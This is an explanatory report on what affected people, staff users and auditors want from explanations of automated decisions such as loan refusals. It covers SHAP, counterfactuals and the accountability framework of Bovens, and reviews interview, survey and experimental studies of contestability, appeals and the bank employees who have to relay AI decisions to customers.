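# What people want from explanations of AI decisions, and whether explanation can serve accountability

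## What counts as an explanation, and what accountability requires

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or continued access to an account. Some of these systems apply a short rule that a person wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from past cases, and the resulting model can be too complex for even its developers to follow. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develop methods for showing how such systems reach their outputs, and European Union law gives people some rights to ask for an explanation. Many researchers and legislators expect explanation to help people hold the deciding organisation to account, but whether it does depends on what "explanation" and "accountability" mean.

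Three groups ask for explanations. Affected people, whom some studies call "decision subjects", are the people a system makes or shapes decisions about. Users, such as loan officers, doctors and caseworkers, work with a system's output. Auditors, who include regulators and independent researchers, examine a system from outside the team that runs it. A refused loan applicant knows her own finances but almost nothing about the system. The loan officer sees her file and score, has to decide whether to rely on them, and may have to defend the result to her in person. An auditor may look at thousands of refusals and have no particular interest in hers.

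### One refusal and its explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by taking their annual income in thousands of euros and subtracting 10 for each missed payment on file. It approves the loan if the score is 30 or more. An applicant who earns 36,000 euros and has two missed payments scores 16, so the bank refuses her the loan.

A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produced the output. Here it takes one line: 36 − 20 = 16, and 16 is below 30. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But the developers of a neural network can inspect every number inside it and still not know which internal quantities matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation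 to trace an unbroken causal chain through the model, refer to things that are really there, and be open to refutation.

They also separate two senses of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Behavioural faithfulness means the explanation yields the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness means the steps in between match too. Someone who believes the bank subtracts 5 per missed payment plus a flat 10 for everyone will also get 16 for this applicant, but will get the next one wrong. A lookup table listing the correct score for every possible applicant would always be right, but it would contain no subtraction, so 36 − 20 would be a false description of how it worked.

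Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output, relative to a point of comparison. Say the average applicant earns 40,000 euros and has 0.5 missed payments, which gives a score of 35. For a rule like this one, if the inputs are independent, SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, calculates each input's share by multiplying its weight by its difference from the average.

- Income: 1 × (36 − 40) = −4
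- Missed payments: −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15

Subtracting 4 and 15 from 35 gives 16. In more complicated models, an input's share depends on which other inputs were counted before it, so SHAP averages that share over every possible order. LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the case being explained.

The breakdown depends on which applicant she is compared with. If that applicant has an income of 50,000 euros and no missed payments, the same refusal breaks down into −14 for income and −20 for missed payments. Both breakdowns are correct, so a bank that chooses the comparison also determines how large her income problem looks.

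A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to differ. The bank would have approved the applicant's loan if she had missed no payments, which would have given her a score of 36, or if she had earned 50,000 euros, which would have given her exactly 30. It would also have approved the loan if she had earned 40,000 euros and missed one payment. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider this a serious difficulty for people who want to challenge a decision.

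If the bank used a language model to assess applications, the model could also write an explanation of why it refused her. This self-explanation would be more text from the same system, and it could read well without being faithful to how the model reached the decision.

All of these explain what caused the refusal. A justification gives reasons why a decision, or the rule behind it, is right or lawful. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. To justify this refusal, the bank would have to say why one missed payment should weigh as much as 10,000 euros of income, why the cutoff is 30, what evidence it has that people below the cutoff repay less often, and why the law allows it to use these inputs. The calculation 36 − 20 does not provide those reasons. Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means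 to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and drew a similar distinction between descriptive explainability (how the system works) and normative explainability (the reasons and norms behind it).

### When the missed payments belong to someone else

Now suppose both missed payments belong to another person with the same name. The applicant has never missed one, so her correct score is 36 and she should have the loan.

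The decision is wrong, even though every causal explanation given above is still true and completely faithful to how the system made it. The system did compute 36 − 20, the missed payments on file did pull her 15 points below the average applicant, and the bank would have approved her if the file had shown none.

Credit records sometimes contain another person's debts. *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy organisation, describes "mixed files", credit reports that include the debts of people with similar names and Social Security numbers. It cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five US consumers had a verified error in a credit report, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to get them denied credit or charged more for it. In an Austrian damages claim published by JUSLINE, a legal database, the claimant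 alleged that a bank had refused a 369,000-euro loan because of a 138-euro collection entry that concerned a different person.

In the loan example, a person or a matching program attached a record to the wrong customer before the scoring rule ran. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic explanations cover a model and can leave the behaviour of the wider system unexplained. A complete explanation of the bank's model would therefore leave out this mistake, even if the model were a neural network and researchers understood every part of it.

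An explanation would still help her find the error if it showed a recorded value that she could check against a fact the bank does not know. If the letter mentions two missed payments, she will see the problem at once, because she knows she has missed none. But if it only says that an income of 50,000 euros would have been enough, she may look for a better-paid job instead.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, state this formally. The actual decision applies a threshold to the model's estimate, using the values on file. The "epistemically correct" decision applies the same threshold to the true probability, using the person's true values. They prove that if the model is assumed to be correct, and the person can show that it would have decided differently given her true values, then the decision is open to challenge.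 The bank could defend the decision only by questioning its own model. But the error must change the result. If only one of the two missed payments had been the namesake's, the corrected score would be 26 and the refusal would stand.

They also prove that counterfactuals and LIME, even combined with sound intuitions about how decisions should go, are not enough to establish such an error. Suppose two applicants have each missed two payments, and one earns 50,000 euros and the other 49,900. The bank approves one and refuses the other. The refused applicant objects that people so alike deserve the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues accept two further grounds for reversal besides wrong data. Either models with an equal claim to be right disagree about the person, or the model left out relevant facts. Their argument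 holds the decision maker to its own principles. An applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair needs a different argument, and she needs a justification from the bank that she can challenge.

### Accountability as a relation

In everyday speech, "accountable" is often just praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, separates this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account. The definition that researchers on algorithmic systems most often borrow comes from his earlier work on European Union institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation of what it did and a justification for doing it. The forum can question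 the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

Account-giving, as Bovens describes it, usually has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did, providing data on its tasks, procedures or outcomes and often, especially after a failure, explanations and justifications. The forum then questions the actor, and may dispute whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment. The actor may face consequences ranging from fines and criminal penalties to a ruined reputation. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if none are imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without the power to impose sanctions.

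In this scheme, the bank's letter belongs to the first stage and, even with the full arithmetic, fills only part of it. It leaves out how often records end up in the wrong file, who checks for that, and why the rule is fair. Nobody has yet questioned the bank or judged its answer. Publishing the formula on a website would not fix this because, as Bovens points out, transparency does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise the information.

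It is also unclear whether the applicant is a forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) counts people harmed by blameworthy conduct as members of the forum, entitled to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds the public as a third party alongside actors and forums. In this account, regulators are the forum, and courts often settle disputes over harm. The three-party account fits the applicant's position better, because she can write to the bank but will usually need a court, a regulator or an ombudsman to make it reply seriously.

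It can also be hard to tell who should answer for a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The credit bureau may have mixed up the files, the bank chose the rule, a supplier may have written the software, and a loan officer signed the letter. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at its head, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to what that individual did. An explanation of the score doesn't show who did what or which of them should answer for it.

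A forum must also be able to check what it is told. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested automatic checks on synthetic decision records and found that a false record could pass every one. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability, and Brandes reports that some of them described colleagues adjusting the content and timing of records, or making things up.

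### Contestability, recourse and justification

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that an explanation of an automated decision might serve.

Recourse is the ability to change something about one's situation and get a different decision next time. For the applicant, that means earning 50,000 euros and applying again. Recourse assumes that the refusal was sound and that the bank and the applicant are cooperating. For a woman whose file wrongly includes the debts of someone with the same name, it is bad advice, because she would need to earn another 14,000 euros a year to make up for payments she never missed.

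Contestability is the ability to challenge a past decision and have it revoked or changed. The applicant suspects that something went wrong, and the bank may prefer that she not find out what. Huang and Grote define contestability by whether she has information she can use as a basis for demanding revocation. They require evidence strong enough to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should overturn the decision. Either way, information alone does not get her the loan. Brandes observes that a good decision record makes a challenge possible but does not create a right to challenge or a procedure for doing so.

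Justification, as Huang and Grote use the term, concerns the model as a whole and everyone subject to it. It covers whether the model is reliable and fair, and whether the institution should be using it at all. The burden lies with developers and the deciding organisation, because ordinary people cannot test a model's reliability themselves. Other writers, including Brandes, also ask for the justification of a single decision. Even if the bank's rule is well tested and lawful, its refusal of this applicant could still be a mistake.

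None of the three amounts to accountability. The applicant could find a better job and get her loan next year without the bank answering for the first refusal. Or she could contest the refusal successfully, and the bank could correct her file and approve the loan but leave the matching procedure unchanged for the next person with a common name.

Five questions help to tell such outcomes apart in real cases:

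1. Who asked: an affected person, a user or an auditor?
2. What did they ask for? An applicant may want her file checked, a way to succeed next time, or a defence of the rule.
3. What kind of explanation did they get, if any?
4. Who could judge it, with what access to evidence and what power over the organisation?
5. What changed as a result: the decision, the rule, the organisation's conduct, or nothing?

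## What affected people ask: studies of job seekers, pensioners and landlords

In most studies of what affected people want to know, researchers showed participants an automated system and invited questions. Participants usually imagined a decision about themselves or judged one about a fictional person, so these studies mainly record what people expect they would want to know.

### Job seekers and pensioners question two systems

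Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people, recruited mainly through an employment agency and at an apartment complex of mostly retirees. Half of them discussed an algorithm a private company developed for Austria's public employment service. It used features such as age, education and nationality to predict a job seeker's chances of finding work, and counsellors would have seen its scores when deciding what support to offer. The project stopped in 2021 over privacy objections, before the system went live. The other half discussed a wristband for older people in care, which raises an alarm when the wearer falls and also records sleep, movement and eating.

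Each participant imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt the system. For 15 minutes they could ask anything, and a researcher answered aloud. For another 15 minutes before voting, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers.

Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four categories:

- **System specifications (187 questions):** which features the system considers, what it can do, what mistakes it makes.
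- **Usage (89):** how people operate it, how it would affect conversations between counsellor and job seeker, how anyone could correct it.
- **Context (69):** why the institution wants it, how it would be tested, whether deploying it is right.
- **Data (43):** what the training data contain, where they come from, whether they are safe.

Specification questions were the most common partly because of the study's method. Many of them, and most of the data questions, came up only after participants had received the developers' list, and some repeated it word for word. But most of the 31 questions about features came up before participants saw the list, and 28 concerned the employment algorithm. Several people wanted to know how it would handle their own case. One job seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Only four questions were about who was responsible for the deployment.

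The researchers also sorted the questions by "explanatory stance", an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrate with an alarm clock. In the mechanical stance, the clock buzzes because a circuit closed; in the design stance, because its makers built it to buzz at the set time; and in the intentional stance, because its owner wants enough time before work. A participant who asked for the sample size of the training data was taking the mechanical stance. Asking how to correct the system fits the design stance, and asking whether counsellors would now have to perform better fits the intentional stance. A mechanistic explanation answers only mechanical questions, but anyone who wants to judge a justification also has to know what the institution is trying to achieve.

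Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a deployment, while those who saw low risks asked how the system operates. But this is largely a comparison between two very different products. Participants generally considered the wristband low-risk, and it drew 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation, such as whether you can shower with it. Most of the 18 questions about intentions concerned the employment algorithm, but opinions of its risks varied widely from the start. People may question an employment agency's motives because it has power over them, whatever risk they assign to its software. The study had 12 people per system, too few to separate these explanations.

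The answers changed some people's opinions of the employment algorithm considerably. One counsellor learned that a variable called "regional labour market" also stood in for where a person lives, and called this discriminatory. Six people voted against the algorithm, five voted for it and one declined to vote, while 11 of 12 accepted the wristband. Yet self-reported understanding rose for only four participants and fell for six. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," one job seeker said. That may well be progress, since people who learn more about a system also discover gaps in their understanding. The same job seeker asked whether the researcher would have voted yes. Someone in that position may benefit more from an adviser they trust than from another half-hour of answers.

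Nine of the 24 participants were counsellors, care workers and a doctor, who would use these systems. The totals combine their questions with those of the job seekers, retirees and relatives, so they do not show what affected people alone would ask.

### A warning letter to people who rent out their homes

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that their city had accused them of doing so illegally. They based the scenario on a system designed for Amsterdam, which the city had not deployed by January 2024. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) estimates the probability of an illegal holiday rental. Officials then decide whether to investigate.

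Each participant received a mock letter with their own name and their city's logo. It contained a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to 21,750 euros and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers then showed them an information sheet about the system, with a SHAP-style feature attribution. The street code added 3.87 to the risk, an entry for whether the reporter was anonymous added 2.5, and the description of the property added 0.95.

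All the participants, however much they knew about AI, first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the attribution. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed. Don't give me these numbers."

The participants imagined three situations in which they might receive such a letter: they had broken the rules, they had a licence that the city had overlooked, or they had never rented out the home. In the first case they would need to see the rule, in the second the city's licence record, and in the third the evidence, such as an advert or the neighbour's report. A contribution of 3.87 from the street code is compatible with all three and, unlike the missed payments in the loan applicant's letter, gives the recipient nothing to check.

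Participants' requests fell into three groups.

To make sense of the decision, participants wanted to talk to the official handling the case, and some would have paid for legal advice if the penalty were high enough. They asked for a short, clear account of their own case, and one suggested putting further detail at the end. People who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the model worked, because they could not see how they would use that information. Those who knew more wanted to ask about bias and privacy in the data. The people interested in challenging the model's weights or development had experience of AI fairness, and only two of the 21 participants had worked on AI from that perspective.

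To contest a decision, participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could deal with unusual cases. Many also wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Most would clear their own name first, and thought that challenging the system itself would work better as a group. One said they would consider discrediting the AI only if other people got the same letter. A group could also compare cases and notice a repeated error, which a single recipient could not do even with a perfect explanation of one decision.

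**Clear responsibility.** Participants agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One proposed that officials contact people before sending any warning, discuss the reasons with them and, if the system was wrong, stop it from flagging them again. Another said city hall should answer for the system even if an outside company had built it. In Bovens's terms, the forum would then hold the organisation as a whole to account.

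A better explanation would help people understand the letter. The other requests require staff, money and someone with the power to withdraw the warning. Yurrita and colleagues point out that public bodies often lack the resources for this, and moving staff from making first decisions to reviewing them may not free enough people.

All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. A few said they read the information sheet only because the interview required it, and some did not think of objections to the system until they had read it. Real recipients who skipped the sheet might therefore contest less than these interviews suggest.

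### How much explanation, appeal and human decisions matter

Interviews show what people ask for but not how much each thing matters to them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had failed. They randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether and how Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The explanation gave the weight of each factor and some counterfactuals.

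Participants who saw an explanation rated the information as fairer, and participants who read that Kim could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer. After allowing for the other factors, explanation accounted for about 22% of the variation in information ratings, and contestability for about 14% of the variation in procedure ratings. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on either. Procedure ratings predicted overall fairness more strongly than information ratings did, with regression coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27 respectively.

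Even so, participants did not think an appeal gave Kim much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 when there was no appeal. The rating rose to −0.81 when Kim could object and send more information, and to −0.65 when a new human reviewer would make a fresh decision. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants read only that an appeal was available, not how it turned out.

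In a preliminary study of 58 people, 43% preferred an explanation that combined factor weights and counterfactuals, the most popular kind. Twenty-eight of the 58 said they would contest the factors or their weights. A lender decides by weighing factors, so the weights are part of the grounds for a refusal. The people who rented out their homes had little use for similar numbers, perhaps because the city accuses a person of a specific act, and weights cannot show whether the person did it.

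In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,919 job seekers in the United States each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the probability that people chose a system.

| Feature of the hiring system | Change in probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
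|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| "Meaningful explanation" | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

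The experiment also tested why people value procedure. An appeal was worth only 0.1 percentage points more to applicants when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10% (90% confidence interval −2.0 to +2.2). If applicants wanted an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, the increase should have been larger. Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to treat any change within 5 points as negligible. Changes in the value of the human evaluation option, the audit and the explanation also stayed within that limit. The value of human involvement fell somewhat at the highest error rate, the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts, but this result depended on the statistical model.

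Respondents valued having an AI screen people before a human decides almost as much as having a human decide about everybody, and the gap did not grow with the error rate. Yet when the AI screens first, no human sees the people it rejects, so the human decision-maker cannot correct wrongful rejections. Respondents may want a human for reasons other than catching mistakes, such as respect, or they may not have thought through what screening means.

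Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that applicants doubt an appeal would work at a company whose system makes many errors, which would cancel out its greater usefulness there. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so every system made errors that an appeal could correct. The figure for explanation calls for particular caution because respondents saw only the words "meaningful explanation" and never read one. Appeals also required nothing of respondents in the experiment, whereas a real one takes time and may fail.

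Human involvement was among the features these job seekers valued most, but it made no detectable difference to the people judging Kim's loan. Wang and colleagues suggest that the roles differed, since the human in the job seekers' study made the decision, while the bank employee only supervised the system. The employee also saw only the cases in which the system had low confidence. Adding a supervisor of this kind may therefore not give applicants the human decision they want.

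### What people would give up for an explanation

Earlier research in the United Kingdom asked whether people would accept less accurate decisions in return for an explanation. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating AI decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors chose between three systems in each of four scenarios. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but gave full explanations, the second was as accurate as the expert and gave partial explanations, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

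| Preferred system (votes out of 36) | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than an expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, almost all jurors gave up the explanation. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," one group wrote about kidney transplants. That applies to the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who keeps being passed over might ask more questions. Jurors gave explanation more weight in recruitment and criminal justice because it could help people improve their prospects and help humans find bias in the system. Also, a patient and a stroke doctor both want an accurate diagnosis, whereas an applicant and an employer may not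 agree on what makes a good decision.

The organisers chose accuracy levels to make the choices clear rather than to match actual performance, so the votes do not measure how much accuracy people would give up in a real system. The recruitment result also differed between the cities. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jury split evenly between all three.

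The organisers intended the juries to inform guidance on explaining AI decisions, and two of the study's authors worked at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. In 2020 the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, published guidance that lists six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
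- **Data:** what data the organisation used, and how.
- **Fairness:** what it did to avoid bias and treat people equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure.
- **Impact:** how the system and its decisions may affect people and society.

This list covers much more than feature attributions and counterfactuals do, and several items resemble what participants in the later studies asked for. A person accused of an illegal rental could use a rationale explanation to find out which rule the city thinks they broke, and a responsibility explanation to find out who to call.

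Later surveys differ on whether people value accuracy or explanation more. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable and asked them to set the balance on a slider. Participants put accuracy first. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents through a panel run by the research organisation NatCen. According to NatCen, the British public put explainability first. The jurors' votes suggest that such results depend heavily on which decisions researchers ask about, so neither survey establishes what the public wants in general.

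In the UK survey, published as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, and 61% said the same of information about how AI systems had made decisions about them. Respondents could choose both, so the figures do not show which they would prefer if they could have only one. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of its use to predict loan repayment. Most respondents were therefore judging safeguards without knowing that organisations used AI for these decisions.

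### When the refusal is real

Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with people who had dealt with public-service applications in the United States and India. The researchers asked about the whole process, from applying to appealing, and paid attention to race and immigration in the United States and to caste and rural life in India. They found that people needed an explanation of a denial to contest it, but that an explanation was not enough, because some were afraid to contest and others had no access to legal knowledge. The researchers also rejected the assumption that human review alone makes a decision process accountable.

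Fear of this kind hardly featured in the rental interviews, where everyone had a degree and the accusation was hypothetical. An immigrant who depends on a benefit may want a refusal reversed as much as those participants would, and still not appeal. Organisations therefore cannot take a small number of appeals as evidence that people accept their decisions. Nor can they take a large number of users as evidence of acceptance. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 7.8% of the job seekers doubted that employers have the right to make decisions with AI but still intended to apply to employers that use it this way.

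## What users ask: staff who must act on a system's output or defend it

When a refused applicant asks why, the question often goes to an employee who did not make the decision and may not know how the system reached it. That employee is a user of the system and has questions too. Users have to decide what to do with an output, and some also have to defend it to the person it affects.

### Catalogues of users' questions

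Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. They drew on earlier lists and on what existing XAI methods could answer, then asked 20 design practitioners at IBM which of the questions came up in their work. The list has nine main categories, which a loan officer could apply to the applicant with an income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments:

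| Category | A loan officer's version |
|---|---|
| Input | What data did the developers train the system on? |
| Output | What does a score of 16 mean, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is the system wrong? |
| How | How does it score applicants in general? |
| Why | Why did it refuse this applicant? |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? |
| What if | What would she score with one missed payment? |
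| How to be that | What would have to change for it to approve her? |
| How to still be this | How much more could she earn and still get a refusal? |

A feature attribution addresses the "why" question, and a counterfactual addresses "how to be that". The interviews produced 170 questions, and 124 of them fit one of the categories.

Several designers judged explanations by what users could do with them. One, who worked on supply-chain software, said users need to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines their next step. If the cause is the weather, they can do nothing, but they might be able to fix a smaller problem with one phone call. Another said doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it."

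The list comes from designers' reports of what users ask. Liao and colleagues also started from questions that XAI methods could already answer, so the list may understate needs that no XAI method meets.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors to imagine choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and five teachers to imagine placing students in computer science courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen and described what they would do with the information. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action.

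Only five of the 12 kinds concern the model or how its developers built it. The rest include what other users decided, how to get an error fixed, and what a decision would mean for patients or parents. Participants most often wanted references they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. The mock screen had a search bar for these references, which may have prompted the requests. One doctor would interpret a colleague's rejection of the recommendation differently if it came from a pain specialist rather than a third-year resident. A teacher who saw that the model was 95% accurate asked what would happen to the other 5%.

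Of the roughly 2,660 actions the researchers counted, about 2,190 were mental, such as comparing the recommendation with what the participant already knew. Another 270 took place outside the system, often as conversations with other people, and 200 within it. Because mental actions are included, an explanation that only makes a doctor feel better about a recommendation counts as having led to an action. Evaluations that use the catalogue should therefore check separately whether users changed a decision or consulted a colleague.

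Information about how to get help or report an error led to the most actions outside the system. Participants also wanted to know how long a correction would take. One teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to update a prediction, because the school needs the recommendation when it places the student.

Some users want much less explanation. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts evaluating explanations for an industrial control system skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation. They preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". An engineer setting a machine's pressure can often act on the recommendation alone, but a loan officer also has to tell the customer the reason for a decision.

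### The employee as explainer-of-record

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had each used a workplace AI system for at least three months. The interviews took place at work, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made the decision in each workplace, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

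In healthcare, the system suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and the doctor decided. Doctors wanted help checking its advice against their own judgment. One radiologist wanted a warning when the quality of a scan might limit the system's ability to find a bleed. He also pointed out that the system showed experts and trainees the same thing, although experts need a quick signal and trainees need the reasoning.

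In the management cases, the system assigned shifts and tasks or made recommendations that employees were expected to follow. A crew member at a multinational chain wanted to know why one colleague was always at the bar. Explaining a single day's assignment would not have answered this, because the complaint was about a pattern.

At the banks, the system approved or denied loans, and the five employees in the study told customers the result. Lee and colleagues call an employee in this position the "explainer-of-record". "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The system gave him little beyond "no" or "refer with caution", so he could only apologise.

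Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which employees answer for decisions that the system makes. Their use of "accountability" is looser than Bovens's. In his terms, the customer is questioning someone who can neither give the bank's reasons nor change its decision, while the managers who chose the system are absent. By giving the customer someone to complain to, the bank may face fewer questions itself.

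Each role came from a single sector, and only five people worked in finance, so some of their needs may be specific to banking. But a much longer study of a German bank found the same arrangement.

### Explanations that staff can pass on

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, studied workplaces in banking, recruitment and biotechnology where experts had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule. The banking research ran from January 2019 to January 2025 and included 70 interviews and informal conversations with loan consultants and customers. When the system rejected a loan, it gave the consultant a page of rules that approximated the reason.

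The consultants had an explanation, but many could not make sense of it. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), the system might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Consultants feared losing the customer's respect if they admitted their confusion, so they gave familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds due to inflation, even when these were not the system's reasons. The researchers call this "masking". Customers often left confused, and some moved to another bank.

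Inventing a reason can do more harm than giving none. For example, a loan applicant might be rejected because her file includes missed payments by someone with the same name. If the loan officer blames inflation, the applicant has no cause to check her credit record and may never discover the mistake.

Lee and colleagues recommend "relay-capable" explanations, which employees can use in conversations with customers. The explanation must make sense to an officer who doesn't know the model and to a customer who knows neither the model nor the bank's procedures. The officer also needs enough detail to answer follow-up questions. "Our records show two missed payments" meets these requirements, and the customer can check it. An attribution of −20 for missed payments doesn't meet them, because the officer would first have to explain which applicant the system had compared the customer with.

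When finance workers in the same project designed their own explanations, they wrote them for customers and included counterfactuals. Counterfactuals would help an officer advise a customer who had been rightly refused, but a customer with an error in her file would still need to hear the recorded values.

Mayer and colleagues found that clients were more willing to accept AI decisions when experts tailored explanations to the clients' needs. Tailoring helps experts keep their authority over clients, but acceptance is a poor test of an explanation, since clients may accept a wrong decision when an expert explains it well.

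### The power to override

A loan officer who understands a refusal may also see that it is wrong. Two bank managers in Lee and colleagues' study described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had little opportunity to add it or change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues include missing facts of this kind among their grounds for reversing a decision. An explanation could help the managers identify the problem, but to fix it they would need the authority to override the system, or a colleague who has it.

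*No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) reports two controlled experiments that varied a model's quality and whether users could give feedback. With the weaker model, explanations frustrated users who could not give feedback.

Two field experiments suggest that staff who review AI recommendations need not override good decisions, as employers may worry they will. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports that giving a human banker the final say over AI investment advice at a large European savings bank did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. In research by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

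Staff who are formally allowed to disagree with a system may still be under pressure to follow it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually followed the AI recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves. If only dissent requires a justification, employees have a reason to follow the system even when they think it is wrong. An employer could reduce this pressure by also asking staff for reasons when they follow a recommendation.

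### Whether explanations improve decisions

Users with the power to decide might be expected to decide better with an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between two possible answers, one of them correct.

Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies with different tasks. People given an AI prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). If performance follows a bell curve, a typical person with this support would do better than about 70% of people without support.

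But that comparison does not separate the value of the explanation from the value of the prediction. When both groups had the prediction and only one had the explanation, the difference was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), which means a typical person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people who had only the prediction. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

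Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting, and found larger benefits in the less reliable studies:

| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding an explanation to an AI prediction |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

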